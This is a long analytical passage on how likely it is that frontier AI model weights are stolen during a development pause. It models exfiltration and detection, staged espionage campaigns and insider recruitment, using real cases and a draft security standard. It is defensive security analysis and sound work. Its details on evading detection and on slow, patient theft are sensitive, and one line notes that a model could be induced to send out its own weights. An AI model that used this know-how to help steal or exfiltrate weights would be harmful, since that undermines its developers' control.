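If the chance that the weights were stolen before the pause (s) is 5% and the monthly chance of theft during it (p) is 1%, the probability that they have been stolen is 7.8% after three months and 48% after five years. If s were zero, those figures would be 3.0% and 45%. Earlier theft therefore accounts for most of the total risk in a short pause but makes little difference in a long one.

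An intruder who is already inside when a pause begins, but hasn't finished copying the weights, adds risk early in the pause. Suppose there's a 10% chance that a spy has already reached the weights and needs another 30 days to copy them. If the developer has a 0.57% chance of detecting the spy each day, which corresponds to a median dwell time of 122 days, the spy has an 84% chance of finishing. This adds about 8.4 percentage points to the theft risk in the first month. Extending the pause from one month to twelve adds no risk from this spy, who will have finished or lost access by the end of the first month. The spy would have had the same 30 days if the developer had released the model, so the pause doesn't cause this risk.

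A short pause also gives the developer little time to discover a spy. If each spy has a 0.57% chance of being discovered each day, 94% of those present on the first day would still be hidden after 11 days, the length of OpenAI's September pause, and 60% after three months. A developer that initially saw a 20% chance of having a spy inside, and found nothing in three months, should lower its estimate only to 13%. After a year of finding nothing, it could lower the estimate to 3%, assuming no new spies had arrived. But a year is long enough for most thefts, and the spy may have left with the weights.

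It would be better to search for intruders before training ends. Yoder and colleagues recommend looking for suspicious behaviour, such as a network appliance logging in to an employee's computer, because the BRICKSTORM hackers didn't reuse malware samples across victims. Even a careful search can miss something. In one case, the hackers installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had started investigating, and set it to stay silent for months. A short pause could begin and end before a program like that made its first connection.

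### How long the weights take to leave

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, offer a simple model of the race between copying and detection. It starts at the point where a thief has already reached the unencrypted weights on a server and has to send them out over the network. The number of days needed is:

T = compressed size of the weights ÷ amount of data that can leave unseen each day

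If the defender has a chance p of detecting the thief on any day, the chance that the thief stays undetected until the copy is complete is:

(1 − p)^T

The survival formula for the weights also gives a thief's chance of staying undetected long enough to finish. With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 10 days has a 90% chance of finishing, and one who needs 100 days has a 37% chance. Compression shortens the time needed, from months to days by Brown and colleagues' estimate.

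The paper assumes a 0.1% chance of detecting an intruder each day, which it describes as highly situational. Mandiant's dwell times suggest other values, if we assume the chance is the same every day. The table applies the formula to each value.

| Daily chance of detection | Basis | Undetected for 10 days | Undetected for 100 days | Undetected for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 14-day median, all intrusions | 61% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |
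| 1% | Illustrative | 90% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.57% | 122-day median, espionage | 94% | 57% | 13% |
| 0.25% | 393-day average, BRICKSTORM | 97% | 78% | 39% |
| 0.1% | Brown and colleagues' assumption | 99% | 90% | 69% |

In this model, the length of the pause matters only if it gives the thief enough time to finish copying the weights. A thief who needs 100 days can finish during a one-year pause but not an 11-day one, while a thief who needs 10 days can finish during either. Compression cuts the time needed from months to days, which removes much of the protection that a short pause would otherwise offer.

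A long pause helps a very slow thief only if the daily chance of detection is low. Suppose a thief can send out so little data unnoticed that copying the weights takes 1,000 days. At a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief has about a 0.004% chance of going undetected that long, so even a pause of many years would be almost no help. At 0.1%, the chance is 37%, the same as for the 100-day thief at 1%.

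The rates from Mandiant's cases are a rough guide at best. Many of those intruders were quiet for long periods, and a thief sending out terabytes of data should be easier to spot. But the cases also leave out any intruder nobody found.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't let the chance of detection rise as the thief becomes more active. This matters for pauses because a longer pause gives a thief time to work more slowly. If doubling the amount taken each day doubles the daily chance of detection, the thief gains nothing by slowing down, because the lower daily risk lasts proportionally longer. If doubling the amount quadruples the chance of detection, a slow theft is much safer. A thief who faced a 1% chance of detection a day for 100 days could work at half the speed, face 0.25% a day for 200 days, and raise the chance of success from 37% to 61%. A longer pause would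 then make theft easier, though there must be a limit, since even an intruder who sends nothing runs some risk of discovery.

The model also treats detection as the end of the attack, but someone still has to notice the alarm, believe it and cut the thief's connection before the copy is complete. ITPro's *‘Every hour ransomware goes undetected drastically increases its potential blast radius’* covers a survey in which nearly half of organisations said they had detected an intrusion only after the data was stolen. The security firm ExtraHop, which ran the survey, has an interest in alarming results, but late detection is plainly common.

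### A model with no customers

Brown and colleagues assume that the weights are on a server that answers the public, and that stolen data can leave only among its ordinary replies. A held model has no public users, and if nobody else uses it either, no data can leave this way.

Internal use would still let some data out. Suppose the amount that could leave unnoticed each day is 1% of what it would be with a public service. A theft that would have taken 10 days would then take 1,000. If the thief has a 1% chance of being detected each day, the chance of success falls from 90% to about 0.004%. Even fairly heavy internal use could therefore be much safer than public release, provided the developer actually limits the outgoing data.

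Theft is also harder to hide when a held model has only a handful of users, because its workload fluctuates less. Brown and colleagues point out that servers running a language model do one predictable job, which should make strange traffic stand out, but that their workload varies so much that a thief could hide in the fluctuations. Brown and colleagues also describe strict limits on uploads as one of the most straightforward and effective defences. A developer can make those limits much tighter when no paying customers are waiting for answers.

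These advantages apply to only one route. Brown and colleagues' model excludes an insider who carries the weights out on a storage device and doesn't cover a thief who takes a backup from somewhere less secure. Stored copies can also escape notice because nobody is using them. In at least two BRICKSTORM cases, the hackers copied entire virtual machines and never switched the copies on, so any security software on them didn't run.

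A hold also makes it easier to deal with an intruder who was there from the start. A company serving millions of people can't easily move its model to a new system, but a developer with no customers can build new, isolated storage, move the weights there and delete the old copies. This would cut off most existing intruders, as long as the new system doesn't reuse the old one's passwords, access keys or login software.

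## Espionage operations that need years to prepare

Moving a held model to new, isolated storage would keep out most intruders, but it would also give patient attackers a fixed target. The attack methods on RAND's list that suit them include getting a recruit hired, corrupting a supplier of equipment or software, and hiding a device in a building. Any of these can take years to set up, so a long pause might encourage spies to attempt thefts that would otherwise be too slow.

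### The fixed-target argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Some espionage operations need years before they produce anything.
2. While AI is advancing quickly, a model loses much of its value before a slow operation can deliver it.
3. A long hold keeps the same model valuable and keeps it in the same place.
4. A long hold therefore makes slow operations worth starting.

Attackers in OC5, the most capable category, can carry out operations that take years. Some evidence suggests that models lose value quickly. According to RAND, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a thief who needed 24 months would get a model that rivals could by then train with an eighth of the original computing power, compared with 77% for a thief who needed three months. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*,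 doubts that other states would pay much for a stolen model if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind the frontier.

Only a coordinated pause is likely to keep the model valuable for years, but a unilateral pause can also leave the weights on the same machines in the same building. A developer in a race, by contrast, keeps buying new chips and opening new data centres, and a spy can no longer use a tampered server once the developer has replaced it.

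The conclusion is the weakest step in the argument, because access to a company can outlast any one model. A recruit who joins to steal this year's model can steal next year's instead. RAND also notes that states build hacking tools and infrastructure for repeated use, so each further operation costs them much less than the first. A state may therefore have good reason to start a slow operation even against a developer that never pauses. The argument is more convincing for preparations that work only against one storage site, such as a listening device hidden in its walls.

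### XZ Utils and the Moscow typewriters

XZ Utils is a free set of file compression programs included in many versions of Linux. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who sent a harmless first improvement on 29 October 2021. Over the next year, other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer who ran the project to share control. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first contribution, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in.

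The XZ Utils backdoor took more than two years to prepare and lasted 34 days. A Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins on one system were using too much computing power and investigated. He said that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences", according to TechRepublic's *XZ Utils Supply Chain Attack*. TechTarget quotes him as writing that the affected versions had not yet spread widely and had mostly reached pre-release systems.

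A change to systemd, a program that manages other programs on many Linux systems, also nearly made the attack fail. On 29 February 2024, a developer proposed that systemd stop loading the compression library. This was part of a series of changes to simplify systemd, but it would apparently have defeated the backdoor, which depended on systemd loading the library. The project accepted the proposal on 5 March. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* cites speculation by Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, that the attacker hurried because the change was coming.

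An ordinary software update, by someone who knew nothing of the attack, almost undid years of the attackers' work. This supports the idea that software is harder to attack when it keeps changing. A developer that froze the software around a held model would face fewer new flaws, but it would lose this accidental protection, and any backdoor already in the software would stay there.

The XZ Utils attack also counts against the fixed-target argument. The attacker spent those years on software that other people were constantly changing. Access to many Linux machines would have been valuable whatever was on them.

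The American embassy in Moscow was a Soviet espionage target that stayed in place. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how Soviet intelligence hid bugs inside the embassy's electric typewriters. The bugs detected what a secretary typed and sent it by radio to a listening post nearby. The first typewriter known to have been bugged left for Moscow in October 1976, and others followed in 1977, 1982 and January 1984. Soviet agents most likely fitted the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters.

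An American technician examined the typewriters in 1978 but missed the bugs. He assumed that any tampering would involve the power supply, so he X-rayed only the parts connected with it, but the bugs of that period ran on batteries. In August 1983 the NSA learned of a different Soviet bug in an ally's embassy. This led to Project GUNMAN, in which the NSA replaced the Moscow embassy's electronic equipment and took the old machines home to examine. An engineering technician found the first bug on 23 July 1984. The total eventually reached sixteen, including three at the consulate in Leningrad.

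Maneki also recounts an older case, in which Soviet schoolchildren gave the ambassador a carving of the Great Seal of the United States with a microphone inside.

| Operation | First known step | In place | Discovery | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils backdoor | 29 October 2021 | 23 February 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 34 days |
| Moscow and Leningrad typewriters | Unknown | From October 1976 | 23 July 1984 | About eight years |
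| Great Seal carving | Unknown | 4 August 1945 | 1952 | Six years |

Only the XZ Utils case shows how long the preparation took. The typewriter bugs must have taken a lot of design work, but NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install one in half an hour. Once a state has a working design, it may be able to carry out its next operation quickly.

The typewriters are better evidence that a fixed target attracts continued investment. The Soviet Union produced five generations of the bug and kept delivering improved machines to the same embassy. But the embassy produced new secrets every day, so each extra year of listening was worthwhile. A held model is a single file, and a thief who has copied it has little reason to keep spending. Bugs that pick up speech or typing also can't extract terabytes of weights, although they could capture a password or reveal who has access.

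There has been at least one alleged attempt to plant a listening device at an AI company, though it is not known to be a case of slow state espionage. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges against an OpenAI employee (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). The device was behind a television in a conference room, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The man's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

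### A campaign in three stages

A constant hazard is a poor description of an operation that has to prepare before it can steal anything. For illustration, suppose an attacker must first get a person or device inside the developer, then reach the place that holds the weights, and finally copy them out. Each stage takes eight months on average, with a constant hazard of completion, so the whole campaign averages 24 months. The probability that it has succeeded by month t is:

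1 − exp(−t/8) × (1 + t/8 + (t/8)²/2)

The part after the minus sign is the chance that the attacker has completed fewer than three stages. Its three terms, each multiplied by exp(−t/8), are the chances of having completed none, one or two. The time to complete three stages follows an Erlang distribution, which the table compares with a constant hazard with the same 24-month average.

| Months since the campaign began | Three stages | Constant hazard |
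|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 12 | 19% | 39% |
| 36 | 83% | 78% |

If the staged campaign starts when the pause does, a three-month pause is nearly safe from it. The campaign is less likely to have succeeded than the constant-hazard one until about month 29, and more likely after that. Its monthly hazard rises from 0.6% at month 3 to 3.9% at month 12 and 8.1% at month 36. A developer that extends its pause a month at a time would therefore take on much more risk by adding the thirty-sixth month than by adding the third, even if its security had not changed.

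The XZ Utils attack followed roughly this pattern. Jia Tan needed about 14 months to gain control of the code and another 14 to plant the backdoor, and was still trying to get it into more versions of Linux when Freund found it.

The table leaves out the possibility that defenders catch the attacker. For that attack, if the developer has a 2% chance each month of discovering the campaign and ending it for good, the chance of success by month 36 falls from 83% to 57%, while the chance by month 12 falls only from 19% to 16%. Even a modest ability to find spies helps a lot in a long pause, because a slow campaign has to stay hidden through every stage.

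### Campaigns already under way

The risk in the first three months is very low only if the attacker starts from nothing on the first day, and there is little reason to expect that. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found foreign spies were targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. The threat came from Russia and Persian Gulf states as well as China. States also prepare access well before they need it. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American agencies had plans in 2011 to place millions of physical and digital implants.

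Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, goes further, saying in NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* that he is 90% confident Chinese spies are already inside both companies. This is one person's opinion, and the article cites no specific case supporting it. Even if he is right, a spy on the staff might not have access to the weights.

If the illustrative campaign began a year before the pause and has not succeeded by the time the pause starts, it has a 12% chance of succeeding in the first three months of the pause, compared with 0.7% for a new campaign. After a year without success, the chance that the attacker is still in the first stage is 28%, with 41% for the second and 31% for the third. Most of the early risk comes from the chance that the attacker is already in the third and last stage.

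The earlier start matters less in a longer pause. It raises the risk from 19% to 48% over one year, and from 83% to 92% over three years. A developer planning a pause of a few weeks should therefore worry far more about existing campaigns than about any the pause might provoke.

Existing campaigns also make it more reasonable to assume a constant hazard. If campaigns have been starting at a steady rate for years, some will be close to finishing on any given day, so thefts will also occur at a steady rate, even though each campaign is slow. A rising hazard applies only to the extra campaigns that a pause prompts.

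For example, suppose existing campaigns produce a constant 1% monthly risk, and a long pause prompts one more. The extra campaign has a 25% chance of being good enough to succeed, and if it is, it follows the three-stage pattern. It adds 0.2 percentage points to the cumulative theft probability by month 3, 4 points by month 12 and 14 points by month 36, when the total is 45% instead of 30%. The fixed-target argument can therefore be right about long pauses even if it is almost irrelevant to short ones.

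A pause could also affect when a spy uses access they already have. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* suggests that attackers might get only "one chance", though Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if they had many. With only one chance, a spy at a developer that is racing to build better models has a reason to wait for a better one. A coordinated pause removes that reason, since no better model is coming for years. Thefts by spies who are ready to act could then cluster near the start of the pause, when the three-stage calculation gives the lowest risk.

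### Undoing an attacker's progress

A developer can undo some of this preparation. Moving the weights may leave a hidden device in the wrong building, replacing equipment may remove a tampered part, and changing encryption keys may make a stolen key useless. Each of these measures can send an attacker back to an earlier stage. The table shows what happens if the developer does this on the first day of the pause, when the illustrative campaign is a year old.

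| Effect on the attacker | Theft by month 3 | By month 12 | By month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 48% | 92% |
| Back one stage | 2% | 27% | 86% |
| Back to the beginning | 0.7% | 19% | 83% |

A single reset protects very well during a short pause but very little during a three-year one, because a determined attacker has time to start again. Repeated resets help much more. If the developer reset the attacker's progress at the start of every year, the three-year risk would be 47%, and if it did so every six months, the risk would be 22%. Resets would not help against an attack with a constant hazard, because the attacker has no accumulated progress to lose.

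Project GUNMAN was a reset of this kind, and Maneki's account suggests how hard it would be to repeat one every six months. The NSA's deputy director for communications security gave his staff 100 days to replace the embassy's equipment. They tested and X-rayed each replacement item, sealed it so that tampering would show, and shipped about ten tons in total. The Soviet Union might have interfered if it had known the purpose, so they kept it secret from most embassy staff, who thought they were getting an upgrade.

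Even so, the replacement was incomplete. The embassy had no central inventory and needed 250 typewriters, but the NSA could obtain only 50, which went to the most sensitive areas. Only six of the sixteen bugs eventually found were in the machines sent back to the United States. Inspectors found the other ten in typewriters still in use in Moscow and Leningrad, because by then they knew what to look for. If the NSA had thrown away the old equipment without examining it, those ten bugs could have kept working.

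A frontier developer would have an advantage over the embassy, because it could choose a site in a friendly country. But it would need an accurate list of every machine, backup and key that could expose the weights, and it would have to trust the replacements. A large order for new equipment might help an attacker who had already compromised a supplier.

One precaution is to avoid depending on a single supplier. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, requires connections between the most secure sites to pass through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier. A spy who corrupted one supplier would still have to defeat the other's device. If that took a second, independent three-stage campaign, the chance that both campaigns had succeeded would be 3.7% by month 12, compared with 19% for a single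 campaign. By month 36 it would be 68%, compared with 83%, so the second supplier also reduces the risk by a larger proportion in a short pause than in a long one.

The strongest defences also take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers can't add secure buildings and specialised hardware at short notice. Their task force wants developers to prepare early enough to reach SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. In the illustration, a campaign already a year old would have a 25% chance of succeeding during those six months. A developer that hadn't prepared would need much longer, though a pause of several years might give it time to build a better store and move the weights there.

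New construction gives spies another opportunity. In 1979 the United States began a new office building for its Moscow embassy, but it was so full of listening devices that the government eventually rejected it. An AI developer could control its own construction site far better than the United States could in Moscow. But it would still have to staff the new building, and a recruit who had earned the company's trust could move there along with the weights.

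## Current and former insiders over a long hold

Many people could help a thief, including a recruit who moves with the weights to a new building. Some insiders can copy the weights today. Others once could, but have since left the company or changed jobs. A larger number never had access but know how the storage and its defences work.

As staff leave, more of this knowledge ends up outside the company. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people can copy the weights, another 1,000 know the system, and 15% of each group leave and are replaced every year. After an 11-day pause, about five people who know the system would have left, and probably none who could copy the weights. After five years, 750 who know the system and 75 who could copy the weights would have left. A pause could also raise turnover. If it were unilateral, rivals would still be training new models, and some researchers would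 want to join them.

### What a leaver can still give an attacker

When a developer closes a leaver's accounts, that person can no longer log in, open the weight store or approve anyone else's request. This protects the weights only if the developer also changes any shared passwords and encryption keys the leaver knew. Closing accounts can't recover files the leaver has already copied, or stop them from telling others where the backups are, what sets off an alarm, which colleagues have access and which of those colleagues are short of money.

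A former insider's knowledge of a developer's systems usually goes out of date. If a tenth of the relevant details changed every month, only 28% of that knowledge would still be correct after a year. But if the developer froze its systems for the length of a hold, someone who left in the first month could still describe them accurately in the fifth year.

Closing employees' accounts when they leave may be too late to prevent theft. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

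Ding had worked at Google for three years before the thefts began. By then a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A background check when Google hired him might have found nothing. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his identity card while he was in China so that he seemed to be in the office.

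A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the trade-secret counts. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, Hess (2026) reported American sanctions on companies and other bodies tied to him (*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

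The Ding case is weak evidence about state espionage. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, and his lawyers said that he had copied personal notes. The case is better evidence of how long an insider can keep copying. The theft lasted almost a year, although Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A trained spy might do better, but terabytes of weights would be much harder to upload unnoticed than a few thousand pages.

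Stolen files can also remain useful to an employee who changes jobs. Peter Kim took trade secrets before he left the chip company Broadcom, then consulted them while working for a start-up based in China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

An employee who leaves may pass on knowledge without taking any files. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had stolen trade secrets. The final version of the complaint centred on Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, xAI alleged that Li gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him and discussed information connected with xAI's Grok 4 model. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never obtained any xAI trade secrets.

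On 15 June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported. The dismissal was with prejudice, so xAI can't file the same claim again. The judge reasoned that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets. xAI had sued a former employee a month before it sued OpenAI, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*. The ruling suggests that a developer can't count on the courts to keep a former employee's knowledge from a rival, though it doesn't establish that anyone stole anything.

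### Counting people and years

The simplest model of insider theft treats everyone with access as a small, separate risk. Suppose N people can copy the weights, and each has a yearly chance q of doing so for an attacker. The chance of at least one theft in t years is:

1 − (1 − q)^(N × t)

If q, each person's yearly chance of stealing the weights, is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, a pool of 1,000 people has a 39% chance of theft in one year and 92% in five. For a pool of 50, the chances are 2.5% and 12%. The 0.05% is illustrative, not an estimate.

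In this pool model, the risk depends on the number of people with access multiplied by the number of years they have it. A developer that limits access to 50 people could therefore hold an AI model for five years with no more insider risk than one that gives 1,000 people access for three months, since both amount to 250 person-years.

The model treats each person's decision as independent of everyone else's. This assumption fails if one event, such as a round of redundancies or a bitter dispute about the pause, affects many staff at once. It also fails if two colleagues plan a theft together, or if one talks the other out of it. If each person's average risk stays the same, such links make it less likely that anyone steals the weights, because the potential thieves tend to be concentrated in the same few companies. But a dispute, or a fall in morale during a long hold, could also raise that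 average and so increase the total risk.

### Counting approaches

Another way to model the risk is to count the attacker's approaches to insiders. An attacker may offer money, threaten a relative or appeal to someone's politics. If each approach has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes four a month has a 21% chance of succeeding at least once in the first year (48 approaches) and a 63% chance within 50 months (200 approaches).

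Treating each approach as independent is even harder to justify here than in the pool model, because someone who refuses once will probably refuse again. Suppose the 200 approaches go to only 50 people, four times each, and every person is either willing from the start or never will be. If each person has a 0.5% chance of being willing, the attacker's chance of success is 22%, and the 150 repeat approaches don't increase it. Over a long hold, repeat approaches become more likely to work, since a person who refuses in the first year may have debts or a grievance by the fourth.

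Approaching employees can also expose the attacker. Suppose each approach has a 0.5% chance of success and a 5% chance that the employee reports it and the developer shuts down the whole campaign. The attacker will then make only about 18 approaches on average, and the chance of ever succeeding is 9%, compared with 63% if nobody reports anything. In this example, a developer gains more from persuading staff to report approaches than from making them half as likely to accept a bribe, which would lower the 63% only to 39% without any reporting.

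The approach model leaves out people who volunteer. An employee who wants to sell the weights can contact a foreign government without waiting for an offer. The pool model includes volunteers but doesn't account for how hard the attacker is trying.

### How often insiders turn

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, gives the most direct estimate for an AI company. Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer could interact with model weights in their daily research. He also assumes that about 0.5% of staff with access to important research secrets are leaking them to a rival state, through spying or coercion, and that this share peaks at 1% in 2026. The 0.5% rests mainly on an analogy with the Manhattan Project, although he drew on anonymous polls at security workshops for several of his forecasts.

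The 0.5% is the share of staff leaking at one moment, while the pool model needs a yearly rate. If people who start leaking continue for five years on average, a steady 0.5% means that about 0.1% of staff start each year, twice the illustrative rate. But Dean's figure concerns secrets, which are far easier to steal than weights. He puts the most useful secrets at about a kilobyte and a model's weights at two terabytes, two billion times as much data. Many people who would pass on a few lines of text might be unable to copy the weights, or unwilling to take the risk.

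Several of the Manhattan Project's spies are well known, and their dates suggest how long an insider can last.

| Spy | Role | Start of spying or recruitment | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist; at Los Alamos from August 1944 | 1941, in Britain | Confessed in January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Volunteered in autumn 1944 | Identified in about 1950 from decoded Soviet cables; never charged |
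| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | November 1944 | Confessed in June 1950 |
| George Koval | Army technician; at Oak Ridge from 1944 | Before he arrived in the United States in 1940 | FBI inquiries in the 1950s, after he had left the country |

None of the four was arrested before the bomb was built and the war was over. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass went undiscovered for more than five years, longer than many proposed pauses would last. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes publicly identified another Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, more than 70 years after he worked there.

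Fuchs and Koval were already working for the Soviet Union when they gained access. Spies like these, like intruders already in the network, pose a risk from the first day of a hold. A longer hold increases the risk from insiders like Ding, who began stealing three years after he was hired.

The analogy only loosely supports 0.5%. Five spies among 1,000 people is 0.5%, but Greenglass was a machinist, not a senior scientist, and the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Five spies in a workforce of 100,000 would be 0.005%. Recruitment may also have been easier then than it would be now, because the Soviet Union was a wartime ally with sincere sympathisers among Western scientists.

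Much larger collections of cases point to far lower rates. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Department of Defense, studies Americans known to have spied since 1947, and its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 of them. PERSEREC's studies found that most had volunteered to spy, which is a reason to prefer the pool model to the approach model.

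PERSEREC studied known spies, so calculating a rate from its data requires an estimate of how many people had the chance to spy. The 209 cases come to about three a year. If three million Americans held security clearances in a typical year, that is one known spy a year per million clearance holders. At this rate, a pool of 1,000 people would have a 0.5% chance of a theft in five years.

A frontier developer should probably assume a much higher rate. The PERSEREC cases leave out spies who were never caught, and most people with clearances handle nothing as valuable as a frontier model. Governments can also vet their staff more thoroughly than a company can.

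In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure how well large conspiracies keep secrets. He used three secrets that came out: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated, and failings in the FBI's forensic work. He estimated from the number of people involved and the time until exposure that each person had between about a 0.0004% and a 0.0245% chance per year of exposing the secret.

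There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes secrets look harder to keep than they are. For PRISM he counted about 30,000 people, roughly the agency's whole staff, though far fewer can have known about the programme, and this error makes each person look more discreet. His formula also limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63%, however many people know the secret. The biggest problem with applying his figures to a model held during a pause is that he measured public exposure. Spies, unlike whistleblowers, don't want the public to know, so a secret that reached a foreign government and went no further would count as kept.

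The table puts these rates into the pool model, without Grimes's own formula.

| Basis of the rate | Yearly chance per person | 1,000 people, five years | 50 people, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's 0.5%, if leaks last five years | 0.1% | 99% | 22% |
| Illustrative | 0.05% | 92% | 12% |
| Grimes, highest | 0.0245% | 71% | 6% |
| Grimes, lowest | 0.0004% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Known American spies | 0.0001% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% |

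The rates differ by a factor of a thousand, and none of them measures weight theft. The lower rates come from ordinary secrets and ordinary clearance holders, while a held frontier model would be among the most valuable targets in the world. The upper rows therefore seem safer for planning, though their rates could easily be too high.

### A small team for a held model

The number of people who can copy a model's weights may fall during a long pause. With no customers to serve, a developer can withdraw access from most of its engineers and leave the weights with a small team. This is a strong objection to the idea that insider risk must rise quickly in a long hold. Dean forecasts a similar decline in access to research secrets, to about 200 employees during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year.

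The benefit of cutting access depends on when the cut happens. Suppose a developer reduces access from 1,000 people to 50, and each person has the illustrative 0.05% yearly risk.

| When access is cut | Person-years of access over five years | Chance of theft over five years |
|---|---|---|
| First day of the hold | 250 | 12% |
| Evenly over the first year | 725 | 30% |
| End of the first year | 1,200 | 45% |
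| Never | 5,000 | 92% |

If a developer waits a year to cut access, most of its theft risk over five years falls in that first year. Waiting is tempting because a pause that was expected to last weeks gives little reason to reorganise the company, and each extension may look like the final one.

Cutting access also turns 950 people into former access holders. They can no longer copy the weights, but what they know could help an attacker who would otherwise fail. If each adds a tenth as much risk as a person with access, the five-year total rises from 12% to 30%, and the former holders account for most of it. If each adds a fiftieth, the total is 16%. A developer could reduce this risk by changing the storage site, the keys and the procedures after it chooses the small team, so that the 950 know only the old system.

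A smaller team may also attract more attention per person. A state that can manage 40 approaches a year can still make 40 when fewer people have access, and it can concentrate them on the remaining 50 if it learns who they are, possibly from former colleagues. The benefit of cutting the pool from 1,000 to 50 would disappear if each remaining person became 20 times as likely to steal the weights. An increase that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one is plausible, so the true benefit is probably smaller than the table shows.

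Internal use of the model makes it harder to keep the number of insiders small. Researchers who can't copy the weights might still get the model to send the weights out, and Transformer notes that some researchers test versions without the usual safeguards. A developer that wants 500 researchers to use the held model therefore has to count them as insiders, along with its 50 custodians.

### Rules for the people who remain

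The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for clearances. The standard also requires interviews with staff at the top two levels and with their referees. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.

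Only people at the top level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a top-level custodian.

The two-person rule works much better with a small team. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance (Dean's starting figure) of being compromised, independent of the others. With 50 people, there's a 22% chance that at least one is compromised but only a 2.6% chance that two or more are. With 1,000 people, those chances are 99% and 96%. Two compromised people may not know about each other or work the same shift, so the chance that they can steal the weights together is lower still.

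The calculation assumes that an honest colleague will stop a theft. But an intern allegedly used Ding's identity card, which suggests that a colleague may help a thief without knowing it. A second approver who signs whatever a trusted friend asks for adds little protection. The draft standard repeats government advice to consider rotating approval duties. Rotation makes collusion harder, but if it brings in new people, it also increases the number who have had access.

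Under the draft, the company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Most top-level staff would have at most one further check during a one-year hold and four or five during a five-year hold. Ding's uploads lasted less than 12 months, so an insider like him could start just after one check and finish before the next. The standard therefore also requires monitoring throughout, most intensive at the top level, and a new screening if the monitoring turns up something worrying.

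The rules are weakest for the largest group of departing staff. The draft mentions restrictions after employment only for the top level. Staff at the lowest two levels sign an ordinary confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring, which presumably ends when they leave. Some of them will know enough about the system to be useful to a spy. The agreement gives the company grounds to sue them, but it is unlikely to deter someone who has moved abroad to work for a foreign government.

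Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies are limited in how well they can vet people, and leave open whether developers would need government help against the strongest attackers. *AI Security Priorities* also lists vetting for access to sensitive AI as an area where companies and governments should work together. A checker with access to intelligence files might recognise a recruiter's name that a company would not.

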